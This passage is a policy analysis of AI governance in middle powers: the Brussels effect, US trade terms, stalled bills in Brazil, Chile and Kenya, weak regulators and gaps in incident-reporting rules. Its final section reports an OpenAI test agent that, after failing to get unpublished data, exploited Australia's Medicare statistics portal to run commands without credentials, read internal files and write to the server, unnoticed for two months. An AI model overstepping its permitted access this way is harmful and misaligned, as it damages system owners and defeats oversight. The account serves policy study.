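A country that can't bind a developer may still benefit when the EU does. Companies sometimes apply European rules worldwide because a single version of a product is cheaper than two. This is known as the Brussels effect, and the usual example is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Firms rebuilt their systems for storing and processing personal data, and then had no reason to run a weaker system elsewhere.

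Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, doubts that AI will follow this pattern. In an April 2026 essay that Schwab and colleagues summarise, he argued that the expensive part is building the model, which can stay the same in every market. European law mostly adds documents, such as risk assessments and disclosures. A company can give European customers all of these documents and everyone else the minimum, at almost no extra cost, because it only has to leave some out.

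According to the same summary, Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in 2025, argued the opposite: companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice would follow it everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model and customising a model for each market is expensive.

Christoph's and Iradukunda's positions are closer than they look, though much depends on the measure. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself, and he thinks the EU could influence those changes if it specified them early enough. Iradukunda's argument covers only the companies that sign.

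If a developer removes dangerous virology papers from the training data to satisfy the Code, the model will lack that knowledge in Nairobi as well as in Paris. If it protects the model's parameters better against theft, everyone benefits. But the developer has no reason to send Kenya a copy of its risk report for the EU's AI Office. A filter on the model's answers is an intermediate case, because the company could switch it off outside Europe but might decide that the saving is not worth the embarrassment if anyone noticed. Iradukunda therefore seems right about changes made in training, and Christoph about paperwork. Even a change that applies everywhere may work less well in Swahili than in French.

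In his February essay, Christoph is more hopeful about the paperwork. He says a company preparing its first report under the Code could write it for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators could use. He wants the AI Office to set a common format for stating which model version the evaluators tested, what access they had and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation was good enough without repeating it. If the AI Office accepts reports in any form, he expects each country to design its own template. He thinks his argument best fits countries that import AI, because those with industrial ambitions may prefer to build their own evaluation capacity even if it costs more.

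It is too early to know whether companies will adopt the European standard worldwide. The AI Office could begin enforcement only in August 2026, and a company can hardly adopt a standard before it knows what the standard requires. The law firm Slaughter and May says in a briefing on the Act that many of the issues most important to providers of general-purpose models remain unclear.

There is more evidence on whether legislatures copy the EU, and it is mixed. Schwab and colleagues found that no other jurisdiction has adopted the EU's category of general-purpose AI models by name. The EU's separate category of high-risk uses has spread, however. The Chilean government's revised bill follows the AI Act closely, but academics, companies and civil society all opposed it at public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported its progress. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI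 Rules Diverge* treats the South Korean and Chinese rules as distinct models, not as additions to the European one.

This fits an alternative to the Brussels effect that Crum (2025) describes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*. In that account, the AI Act is one of several approaches and interacts with the others in a more cooperative and open-ended way.

Switzerland has gone furthest in relying on the EU. It has almost no rules of its own on general-purpose AI, and an expert who reviewed its entry in the mapping attributed this to reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. If the expert is right, the Swiss will benefit from changes to the models but may have no right to see the documents.

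### Leicht's case against regulating developers from outside

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks middle powers should stop trying to influence how frontier developers build their models. In his January 2026 essay, *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he addresses AI safety campaigners, but his argument applies equally to the governments they lobby.

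Leicht rejects the defence that a domestic law only sets conditions for entering a market. He argues that a company can't feasibly develop a separate AI product for each country, so a condition for entering a vital market is in effect a rule about development. Iradukunda takes a similar view of the technology. Leicht calls the safety chapter of the Code of Practice a very effective tool, but he expects that as soon as a requirement became a real burden, the developer would enlist the US administration and the EU would be unable to enforce it. He is also unsure how much the Code's transparency rules add to those California has already enacted.

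According to Leicht, rules with effects abroad work best when few politicians are paying attention. Officials can settle the details quietly, companies build their systems around the rules, and by the time opposition forms the law is hard to remove. He thinks this may explain the success of the GDPR. That success will be hard to repeat with AI, because governments now regard it as strategically important and Washington watches closely who regulates American companies. He doesn't expect a Democratic administration to be much more welcoming of such regulation.

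Leicht also believes that the attempt does harm because it associates AI safety with European and international control, which makes safety rules harder to defend in the United States. He adds that local campaigners seem indifferent to their own country's interests when they ask it to use its limited influence over Washington for the whole world's benefit. He does think that countries important to the semiconductor supply chain have real leverage, but says that using it to halt AI development would be "economically suicidal".

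He would rather see governments prepare for AI than try to shape it. He thinks criminals will find rich middle powers attractive targets, especially where the government has been slow to prepare. In his view, a government that can't regulate the models can at least pay for defences. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) make the related economic argument that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Leicht said that most countries without their own frontier models will by default get all of the risk and as little of the benefit as possible.

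Schwab and colleagues reply that governments have already made the change Leicht recommends. The great majority of the provisions they mapped concern procurement, public administration, platforms or financial firms. So as a description of what these countries do, his criticism applies mainly to the EU, South Korea and the unpassed bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria.

This is a good answer to the charge that middle powers are wasting their effort, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about regulating developers. If such regulation is as difficult as he says, we would expect to find very little of it. Governments may also have regulated banks and platforms because they could reach them, without ever considering a frontier law. They have done only part of what he recommends. Schwab and colleagues counted legal provisions, which are weak evidence of how much a country spends on cyber defence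 or whether its economy is ready.

Leicht's case is strongest against a small country that acts alone and demands a lot from developers, and weaker when the demand is easy to meet. A developer is unlikely to call the White House over a request for a report that it has already written for the AI Office. His point about limited resources also applies better to campaign groups, which have few staff and one reputation to protect, than to states. In a state, separate agencies handle cybersecurity and consumer regulation, so a government can ask developers for information and still improve its own defences.

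### What the United States has asked of its partners

Recent trade terms support Leicht's claim that Washington watches how other countries treat American technology companies. One example is the White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), which the two governments signed on 26 October. Its digital trade articles never mention AI, but several would limit how Malaysia could regulate it.

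Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes or other measures that discriminate against American companies or digital services. It must also consult the United States before signing a new digital trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". According to The Star's *Malaysia and US ink tariff deal, MOU on critical minerals* (2025), the White House said that Malaysia would not require American social media platforms and cloud providers to pay into a domestic fund. That promise could make a regulator harder to fund, because a levy on foreign technology companies is one way to pay for supervising them.

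*The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, a fact sheet from the US trade representative, refers to digital services taxes in general, but the promise in the agreement covers only discriminatory ones.

The article on market entry matters most for testing because it bars Malaysia from making American companies hand over, or give access to, a particular technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. A law requiring every developer to give a Malaysian institute its model's parameters before release would probably break this rule. Malaysia could probably still require a test through the ordinary chat window, because the testers would see only the model's answers.

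Exceptions in the same article leave some of the other routes open. The article does not apply to government procurement, or to measures taken for prudential reasons, which normally means protecting the financial system. A regulator may also obtain source code or an algorithm for a specific investigation or inspection if it guards against disclosure. Malaysia could therefore ask for more as a buyer, or through its central bank, than it could ask of every company as a condition of entry.

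These exceptions apply only to the article on market entry. A purchasing rule that favoured Malaysian suppliers could still conflict with the ban on discrimination. A training-compute threshold like South Korea's, which Park expected to cover only American models, might also conflict with it. Malaysia could answer that the threshold applies to companies from any country, but the United States might not accept this.

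Physical products raise a further problem because Malaysia agreed to admit American goods that meet American or international standards without additional conformity assessment. A medical device containing a language model is a good in this sense, though a chatbot on a website probably is not. Malaysia might therefore be unable to require its own test of whether the device works in Malay before a hospital can buy it.

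No tribunal decides such disputes under the agreement. A government that believes the other has not kept its commitments may take action under its own law, after consulting the other side when feasible. The agreement enters into force only after both sides confirm they have completed their legal procedures, and either can leave with 180 days' notice. But the United States keeps the right to impose new tariffs for several reasons, including economic security, and an exporting country that fears tariffs may avoid an AI rule it could have defended.

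The trade agreement with Malaysia is only one case, and other partners may have accepted different terms. The United States also works through looser partnerships, such as one Brookings describes called Pax Silica. This American-led initiative on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. At its summit in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI. The EU and Chile were among ten partners that joined the initiative as a result of the summit. The EU did not have to give up the AI Act to join, so the partnership seems a much weaker constraint than the trade agreement.

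American domestic policy may put more pressure on partners than either. An executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it states that it does not create mandatory licensing. A country that required such access by law would be asking more of American companies than their own government does. It could more easily justify asking for the reports that developers already prepare for the EU or California, and limiting its stricter demands to the contracts it signs and the firms it licenses.

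## From a passed law to a funded authority

Even asking a developer for a safety report it has already written requires an official with the authority to ask and the time to read the report. Countries get such an official in stages, and some have stopped at each one. The legislature passes a bill, and a ministry writes secondary rules (decrees and regulations) to settle what the statute left open. The government then names or creates an authority, gives it a budget and hires staff.

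### Bills still waiting for a vote

Brazil's general AI bill passed the Senate and reached the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, in March 2025. It was still there on 5 November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). A committee was waiting for an opinion from the deputy who had been in charge of the bill since May 2025, and no vote had been scheduled. The bill would also make developers pay for the copyrighted works they use in training, which is a source of conflict between publishers and technology companies.

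Politics explains at least part of the delay. If the Chamber changes the bill, it must go back to the Senate, and in June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By July, Congress had put off the vote until after the elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). By 1 October, 37 other proposals had been attached to the bill (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*). Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, so most of the duties would start in 2029 even if Congress passed it in early 2027.

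The Chamber can move faster than this. On 3 December 2026 it passed a bill on competition in digital markets by 311 votes to 160 (*Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais*, 2026). The bill would add a special unit to Cade, the existing competition authority, to supervise the largest platforms. The government wrote it, the national confederation of industry contributed to it, and the banks' federation backed it. The finance ministry estimated that it could save Brazilian companies up to 50.6 billion reais. Deputies narrowed the bill before passing it by raising the number of criteria a platform must meet from four to six. The Senate still has to approve it.

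So Brazilian deputies are willing to regulate large foreign technology companies, at least when organised domestic businesses expect to gain. AI safety has no comparable constituency, because people who are spared an accident don't know that a rule protected them.

On 26 October 2026, after months of uncertainty, a Senate committee in Chile unanimously approved the country's AI bill in principle, leaving the individual articles open. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*, the bill borrows the EU's risk tiers. It would set up a body to supervise compliance, audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units, about US$1.5 million. It would cover Chilean companies and foreign ones domiciled in Chile, which could leave out a frontier developer with no address there.

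In August, however, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that the Chilean government planned to replace the bill's whole text. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the inherited bill incoherent and criticised its European focus on preventing risk. She preferred the United States and Singapore as models because they encourage investment. *Ley de IA en Chile* (Gandolfi, 2026) notes that her ministry had announced its replacement for the end of September but did not deliver it. The committee therefore approved the old text and proposed 4 December as the deadline for amendments. Because the government intends to rewrite that text, the vote is a poor guide to the law Chile will end up with.

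In Kenya, Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 would create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, but a Senate committee has recommended that the Senate not proceed with it. The committee wants legislation to wait for a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). It also fears that harsh penalties and compliance rules could stifle local innovation (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*).

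Kenya's ICT ministry is preparing its own policy and bill. Its principal secretary, John Tanui, told a parliamentary committee that the policy would go to Cabinet by December 2026 and that work on the bill would begin in January 2027, according to The Standard's *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears*. Kenya holds a general election later in 2027, but Brazil's experience suggests that the election won't speed up the work.

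Nigeria's bill would require a regulator to accredit AI auditors and the minister to report every year on compliance. It was still in committee on 30 July 2026, when Schwab and colleagues closed their data set. South Africa is further behind, having withdrawn a draft national AI policy in April 2026.

Malaysia plans to introduce its first AI law in early 2027. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament on 5 October 2026 that the law would be risk-based and that the government was also working on how to enforce it, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia plans first AI law in 2027 as scrutiny intensifies*. Designing the enforcement alongside the bill is sensible, though the minister was describing a plan. Malaysia has, however, recently put duties on large technology companies. In June it began requiring social media platforms to bar children under 16 from holding accounts.

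| Country | Stage reached | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Government drafting a bill | Introduction, planned for early 2027 |
| Nigeria | Bill in committee (30 July 2026) | Committee's decision |
| Kenya | Senate committee advises against the bill | Senate's decision; work on a government bill from January 2027 |
| Chile | Senate committee accepts the idea of a law | Amendments and a vote of the full Senate |
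| Brazil | Bill through the Senate, in a Chamber committee | Opinion of the deputy in charge |
| Peru, Kazakhstan, Vietnam | General AI law passed | Enforcement |

### Statutes that need further rules

Kazakhstan's president signed a general AI law in November 2025, and Vietnam's National Assembly passed one the following month. Both took effect in early 2026. Peru has had a statute since July 2023 but did not issue the regulation implementing it until September 2025. For those two years, Peruvian companies had few details about what the law required of them.

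Schwab and colleagues found only six binding secondary rules among their 101 instruments. Only South Korea's decree implements a general AI law. The other five, from India, Australia, Brazil and the Emirate of Dubai, implement laws on subjects such as online safety, data protection and elections. The count covers only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, which is presumably why it leaves out Peru's regulation.

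This figure overstates neglect, because a decree has to be issued under a statute and hardly any country in the sample has a general AI statute. Countries with bills in progress have not yet reached the stage of writing decrees. When they do, the officials who write these secondary rules will have a good deal of power over how the law applies. South Korea's Act, for example, exempts AI used solely for defence or national security but leaves the scope of that exemption to the decree.

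### New bodies with few powers

Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI. Governments created 31 of them specifically for AI. The other 113 are older, and 84 of those have since received a formal AI mandate.

Forty-eight per cent of the 144 bodies have enforcement powers, but only four of the 31 new ones do: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the Kenyan commissioner, whose office exists only in the bill that the Senate committee wants to shelve. That leaves nearly three in five of the older bodies with enforcement powers, compared with about one in eight of the new ones.

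Existing regulators may not have all the powers they need to oversee AI. A bank supervisor, for example, can inspect a bank but not an AI developer. Still, giving an AI task to a body that already has powers is probably quicker than persuading a legislature to give powers to a new one.

An enforcement authority's powers are also of limited use without duties to enforce. The UAE established its Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data in June 2026, and Schwab and colleagues record that it has enforcement powers. But they found no binding federal rule on general-purpose AI, so the authority has little to enforce against a company that supplies a general-purpose model. The UAE is further along than Brazil in setting up an authority, but it did so without first passing a binding rule on these models.

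Rwanda's Cabinet approved a National AI Agency in the same month. The president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum writes in an allAfrica commentary that the agency will coordinate AI development, adoption, investment and governance, but thinks its mandate leans towards promotion and its power to compel anyone is unclear. Rwanda has no binding AI duties either. An agency that has to attract investment has a reason to go easy on investors, so it would help to give enforcement to a different body.

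Rwanda may already have too many bodies responsible for AI. According to Paul Kimumwe of CIPESA, an African digital-rights organisation, the country's AI policy puts a Responsible AI Office in charge of implementation, while the utilities regulator writes ethical guidelines and the cyber security authority oversees data protection. Unless the new agency takes over some of these jobs, it will be a fourth body. Ethiopia also splits the work among a national AI institute, a technology ministry and several sector authorities. Kimumwe accepts that involving several bodies can make a policy more legitimate, but he expects conflicting priorities and power struggles.

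The same problem is developing in Kenya. Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* warns that the structures in the ministry's draft policy could operate alongside the commissioner proposed in Nyamu's bill. The existing data protection commissioner issued draft guidance on AI in July 2026. If the Senate does shelve Nyamu's bill, Kenya will have one fewer potential AI regulator.

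### Evaluation bodies that cannot act on results

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a public body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office has enforcement powers. The other ten bodies are in the UK, Canada, Germany, India, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France. The UK's AI Security Institute, probably the best known, has no statutory mandate.

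Suppose the Australian institute tests a new model and finds that it gives novices substantial help with a pathogen. The institute can tell the developer, publish the result or brief a minister, but it cannot delay the release or order a safeguard. If the developer disagrees with the finding, there may be no further action.

A reasonable argument for keeping the institutes this way is that developers give them access voluntarily and might give less to a body that could punish them. Stronger powers could therefore make the institutes less useful if they lost access to the models as a result. Access is already a problem for independent evaluators, who told researchers cited by Schwab and colleagues that it is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks.

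An institute doesn't need powers of its own if it has to pass serious findings to an authority that has them. Air accident investigators, for example, often establish what went wrong and leave a separate regulator to decide whether to ground the aircraft. The authority would need a legal duty to consider the institute's findings and the power to act on them. Developers might still become more guarded, but that seems acceptable for the gravest risks, since nobody would be protected if the institute kept its findings to itself.

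Canada is building capacity without a general AI law. It plans to expand its AI safety institute, and its national research council recently advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that such a law is unlikely because the government's priority is commercialisation.

The EU has roughly the opposite problem, because its AI Office has the powers but buys in some of the expertise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has a contract to help the office assess the risk of losing control of such models. The Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027.

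### What the strategies cost and who has paid

Kenya's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 is estimated to cost 152 billion shillings, about US$1.2 billion. Tanui's ministry admitted to MPs that the 2026/27 budget contains no specific funding for developing AI, regulating it or implementing the government's plans.

The strategy was always too expensive for the ministry's own budget. According to Kimumwe, the whole ICT sector received 8.6 billion shillings for the year, mainly to expand broadband, improve digital skills and put government services online. Spread evenly over five years, the strategy's 152 billion shillings would come to 30.4 billion a year, about three and a half times as much. The ministry now says it will approach the Treasury and development partners.

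Kenya may be spending money on its AI strategy even without a dedicated budget line. The strategy covers infrastructure and talent, so some of the money for broadband and digital skills may support it. Egypt and Mauritius pay for their strategies through general programme budgets. Kenya also deserves some credit for publishing a cost estimate, which is needed to calculate the shortfall. Kimumwe found that most African countries that have an AI strategy, or are preparing one, provide neither an estimate nor an allocation.

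The US$76.5 million estimate for Rwanda's policy covers much more than regulation, and the government had raised only US$1.2 million of it by 2023. According to a commentary on allAfrica, roughly 70 per cent of the policy's substantive content concerns skills. The commentary argues that this was deliberate, because a regulator who can't interpret a risk assessment can't judge whether a company has complied.

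The large totals therefore say little about what a regulator would cost. Suppose that an AI unit employs 20 people at a full cost of US$30,000 each:

20 × US$30,000 = US$600,000 a year

The money Rwanda had raised by 2023 would have paid for that unit for two years. In Kenya the unit would cost about 77 million shillings, roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of what the strategy needs each year. People who can test AI models may cost more than this estimate assumes, but even at three times the price the unit would take less than 1 per cent. A government can therefore afford a small regulator even if it fails to fund its strategy.

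It is also unclear how long some of these offices have been missing. Kimumwe dates Rwanda's policy to 2019, while Chowdhury and Das date it to April 2023. The later date seems right, because the allAfrica commentary also mentions the policy's launch in 2023. For Ghana's strategy, Kimumwe gives October 2022 and Chowdhury and Das give October 2023. Officials may have finished the document on the first date and launched it on the second. The wait for Cabinet approval is long by either date, at 40 months from the first or 28 from the second.

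### Who writes the text

Governments in this position often get outside help with the earliest stage. Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy is the most troubling case. Chowdhury and Das, citing the journal Just Security, report that Google committed US$2.1 million to its development. That is more than Rwanda had raised by 2023 to carry out its own policy. They also say that the strategy was explicitly guided by a report recommending "cloud-first" adoption from Google, which sells cloud services.

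The conflict of interest is plain, but its effect on safety rules is less clear. Cloud-first may be reasonable advice for a country that can't afford many data centres. Nigeria's draft bill, which is separate from the strategy, would still place demanding duties on model suppliers. If Google hoped to keep such duties out of Nigerian drafts, it failed. But the bill hasn't passed, and lobbying against it would be harder to trace than funding for a strategy.

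Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh worked with GIZ, Germany's development agency, and with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Neither agency sells cloud services, and Chowdhury and Das accept that both have real expertise. A small ministry would struggle to write an AI policy without such help.

Outside help can still produce unsuitable rules. Kimumwe says that drafters in many developing countries hold little meaningful consultation and tend to copy models from richer countries, which fit local conditions badly. Donors also have a reason to prefer funding documents over inspectors, because a strategy can be finished within a project's lifetime and shown to the donor's own government, while an inspector needs a salary every year. The money Kenya plans to seek from development partners would therefore suit training and equipment better than wages.

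A government could protect itself at little expense by publishing who paid for a draft and who wrote which parts, and by keeping companies out of drafting the sections on enforcement. It could also require outside drafters to estimate the yearly running cost of each body they propose and to say who will pay for it after the project ends. Bangladesh's policy, which proposes seven regulatory bodies, might have looked different if someone had been required to provide this information.

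### The EU's missed deadlines

The EU has more money and regulatory experience than any of these countries, but it fell behind too. Its AI Office has around 140 staff, and data protection law has been in force there since 2018. The two bodies writing technical standards for high-risk systems missed their 2025 deadline, according to Diplo's *The gap between AI rules and AI reality*. Most member states were late in naming their enforcement authorities. In February 2026, the Commission missed a legal deadline for guidance on Article 6, which determines whether a system counts as high-risk.

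Without the standards, companies would have had no agreed way to show that they were meeting their duties. Diplo reports that the Commission therefore proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, by up to 16 months. The EU has since adopted the postponement. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Diplo notes that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original schedule.

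The delay should worry any country that copies the European rules. A bill like Chile's adopts the high-risk tier, which depends on standards that were not ready and categories that the Commission had not explained on time. A new Chilean authority would have to write its own standards and guidance or wait for Brussels. It would be safer to list a few specific uses, such as software that decides who gets a hospital bed, and say directly what their operators must do.

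Diplo fears that the delay will weaken the case for binding rules elsewhere. That may happen, but there is little sign of it yet in these countries. Lincolao objected to the content of European law, and the Kenyan committee's reported concerns were penalties, compliance costs and the lack of a national policy.

The EU's delay also differs from Indonesia's or Ghana's. The EU set a new date by law and kept employing the people who will enforce the rules, so companies can still prepare. That isn't possible when the office that would inspect them has been promised in a strategy with no year attached.

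### Capacity, bargaining power or will

Chowdhury and Das think the main obstacle is capacity. They cite the AGILE Index 2025, which covers 40 countries and puts middle-income ones more than 40 percentage points behind rich ones in carrying out AI rules. They attribute the gap to structural causes rather than political will. The index can't show this, because a state's capacity depends partly on what earlier governments chose to spend. But their account of Bangladesh is persuasive. New regulators there start with officials on temporary assignment from other ministries, so even a minister who wanted to audit AI systems would have no staff to do it.

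Kimumwe puts more weight on political will, and attributes missing funds to a lack of it. He points to the African Union's Malabo Convention on cyber security and data protection, which governments adopted in 2014 but which entered into force only in June 2023. Ratifying a treaty costs little, so slow ratification is better evidence of reluctance than an unfunded strategy is. Yet he reports that 40 African countries have enacted data protection laws, while only 16 have ratified the convention. Many of these governments were willing to pass laws at home but less willing to make binding commitments to each other.

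Weak bargaining power helps to explain why so few rules reach frontier developers, who can leave a small market or complain to Washington, but not why an authority has no staff, because a government needs nobody's permission to hire an inspector. In the 2026 debates, Kenyan senators worried about local innovators and the Chilean government about investment. Brazilian deputies voted for a bill aimed at the largest platforms. Foreign pressure may still have mattered more than the record shows, because governments rarely announce that they have given in to it.

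Lack of "will" is hard to test as an explanation, because one can apply it afterwards to anything a government didn't do. It is more useful to look at whether a government has taken the steps that cost almost nothing. Indonesia had not appointed an ethics council after almost six years, though doing so is cheap. Connecting Bangladesh's government databases is expensive and slow, so failure to do it is little evidence of anyone's intentions. Chile's late text is harder to judge, because a small ministry can miss its own deadline without meaning to.

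On this evidence, bills stall in Brazil and Chile mostly because of a lack of will or agreement, since both countries have legislatures and regulators capable of more. A lack of capacity matters more later, when an authority needs specialists. A shortage of money is partly a problem of will and partly one of capacity, because governments can't afford the totals in their strategies but can usually afford a small regulator.

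Stopping early can also be the right decision. If Kenya had passed Nyamu's bill in 2026, the country would have had a commissioner with enforcement powers but no money in that year's budget. The law would have seemed to protect people while the office was unable to do so. The counter-argument is that a statutory office has a stronger claim on the next budget than a promise in a strategy, and that a legislature that waits for the money may wait forever. Many African data protection authorities began with a law and little funding. The Kenyan committee's advice is defensible if the government keeps to its January 2027 date, but much less so otherwise.

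### Starting with one regulator and a few sectors

Chowdhury and Das advise developing countries against waiting to regulate AI, because unregulated AI is already doing harm. They recommend making government databases work together, training civil servants before the government deploys AI, funding one regulator with real authority, and limiting the rules to two or three sectors instead of covering the whole economy.

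One argument for a single regulator is that it would make better use of staff. If all seven of Bangladesh's proposed bodies began with a dozen officials, as the data authority probably will, they would have 84 people between them, and each would need its own head, office and legal advice. One regulator with 84 people could include a small team that understands machine learning, and companies would know which body to contact.

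Choosing a few sectors makes the work manageable, but it complicates creating a new regulator, because the powers in those sectors usually belong to older bodies such as the central bank or the health ministry. A new AI authority would have to negotiate with them or wait for a statute. One alternative is to put a specialised unit inside an authority that already has powers, staff and a budget, as Brazil's digital markets bill would do. An AI unit inside a central bank or a data protection authority could work in the same way, provided that the legislature pays for the extra staff.

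In Kenya, elections would be an obvious first sector. MPs told Tanui's ministry that politicians were already the targets of fabricated images, and asked for monitoring and reporting systems in all 47 counties. The ministry says it is working with the electoral commission and the communications regulator to detect such material. A small team shared by those two bodies could start work before the government's bill exists, and legislators would see from the team's record what powers it lacked.

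This approach leaves gaps. People harmed by AI in a sector the government didn't choose would have to rely on general law, and powerful industries would lobby to stay off the list. The government should therefore set a date for adding the next sector. A central bank or an electoral commission also can't do much about a model that helps someone grow a pathogen. For such risks, a country that starts small will depend for some years on tests and decisions made elsewhere.

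## Noticing a breach and acting on it

Even an authority with money, staff and legal powers can't act on a breach it never hears about. Many breaches of AI rules happen out of sight, for instance on a developer's own servers during a test that only its staff know about. If the company doesn't report the breach and nobody else is watching, the authority has to wait for a victim to notice something and complain.

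### The four parts of a reporting duty

Lawmakers often deal with hidden breaches by requiring companies to report them. Under Schwab and colleagues' scheme, such a duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report.

Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a man who is having a heart attack to rest at home, and he dies. Any one of four gaps in a reporting rule is enough for the company to avoid reporting the death. If the rule doesn't specify who must receive the report, the company can tell its own safety committee and consider the matter closed. If the rule doesn't define an incident, the company can attribute the death to heart disease rather than bad advice. If there is no deadline, it can keep investigating indefinitely. And if failing to report has no consequence, a company that expects a report to lead to a lawsuit has good reason not to send one.

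In the mapping, 27 provisions require or recommend some kind of incident report, and 19 of them set no consequence for failing to file one. Only six set a deadline in hours or days. The others use words such as "promptly", leave the timing to later rules or don't mention it. Three provisions have both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those are EU law and the third is Brazil's Resolution 615, which applies only to courts.

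| Rule | Who is told | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authorities, or the AI Office for some providers | Serious incident | Graduated schedule | Fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
| Guidelines from CERT-In, India's cyber emergency team | CERT-In | Cyber incidents, including attacks that use AI | Six hours | None stated |
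| South Korea's AI guidelines for finance | Financial supervisor | AI incident that could become a systemic risk | "Immediately" | None; the guidelines are voluntary |

Nine of the 27 provisions apply to the company that provides the AI. Three of those nine are binding and in force, all of them European. Outside the EU, no provider in the sample has a binding duty to report a serious incident. The study leaves out American law, including California's 2025 statute, which imposes duties related to "critical safety incidents".

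Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no incident-reporting duty of their own, although EU law imposes one in France and Germany. A country can have many AI rules and still not require incident reports. Schwab and colleagues recorded 32 provisions in the United Arab Emirates across the four areas they studied, none of them on incident reporting, while three of Israel's eight cover it. Two of Australia's 45 provisions cover reporting, but neither places a binding duty on developers.

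Policymakers sometimes leave out penalties on purpose. India's governance guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents to which companies could report without fear of a penalty, and an advisory committee on AI in finance wanted supervisors to take a "tolerant, good-faith approach". People are more willing to admit a mistake if they won't be punished for it. But a government can go easy on companies that report incidents and still fine those that hide them.

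Few of these rules cover near misses, in which something almost goes badly wrong, and no binding rule in the sample requires a company to report one. The EU's Code of Practice defines a near miss but lets the developer decide whether it matters enough to report to the AI Office. The Korean financial guidelines are stricter, because a concern that an incident may occur is enough to trigger a report. This seems the better design for frontier models, since learning that an agent nearly escaped its test environment could help a government act before one does escape. But a supervisor may receive more reports than it can read.

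### Bans that nobody has to watch

Prohibitions have a similar gap. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 provisions that forbid a use, capability or outcome of AI, and 56 per cent of them include no means of detecting a breach. Over half of the rest leave monitoring to the company or agency they restrict. Only about eight of the 127 identify an outside monitor, such as a ministry that buys AI in Japan or a returning officer in a Singaporean election.

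Of 39 absolute bans, 27 name no means of detection, a much higher share than among conditional bans. This is because governments tend to put absolute bans in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, police work or damage to a reputation. Conditional bans are mostly in administrative law, where a supervisor already inspects the people it regulates.

These figures understate the strength of criminal bans. A law against murder doesn't name a detection mechanism either, but police can enforce it because a murder leaves a body and often a witness. A ban on sexual images of children can be enforced in much the same way once the images circulate. A breach is harder to detect when no victim knows about it, as when a company trains a model with a forbidden capability and stores it on its own servers.

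Ninety of the prohibitions concern how people use AI, and only 24 concern what a system can do. An authority can test for a capability before release, but it can punish a use only after it has happened. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Only one prohibition deals with help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none deals with the capability to carry out cyberattacks. More such prohibitions may exist in national security rules, which the study did not cover.

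### The OpenAI agent in Medicare's statistics portal

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, and nobody, including OpenAI, knew for almost two months. OpenAI had given the agent questions about public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

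The agent did not have the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and failed. It then turned to the statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June (still 18 June in California), the agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back.

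OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. The Australian government also believed the agent had reached no personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later described the hack as minor. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggested that it may still have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), the agent may also have affected the statistics institute, New South Wales's crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department.

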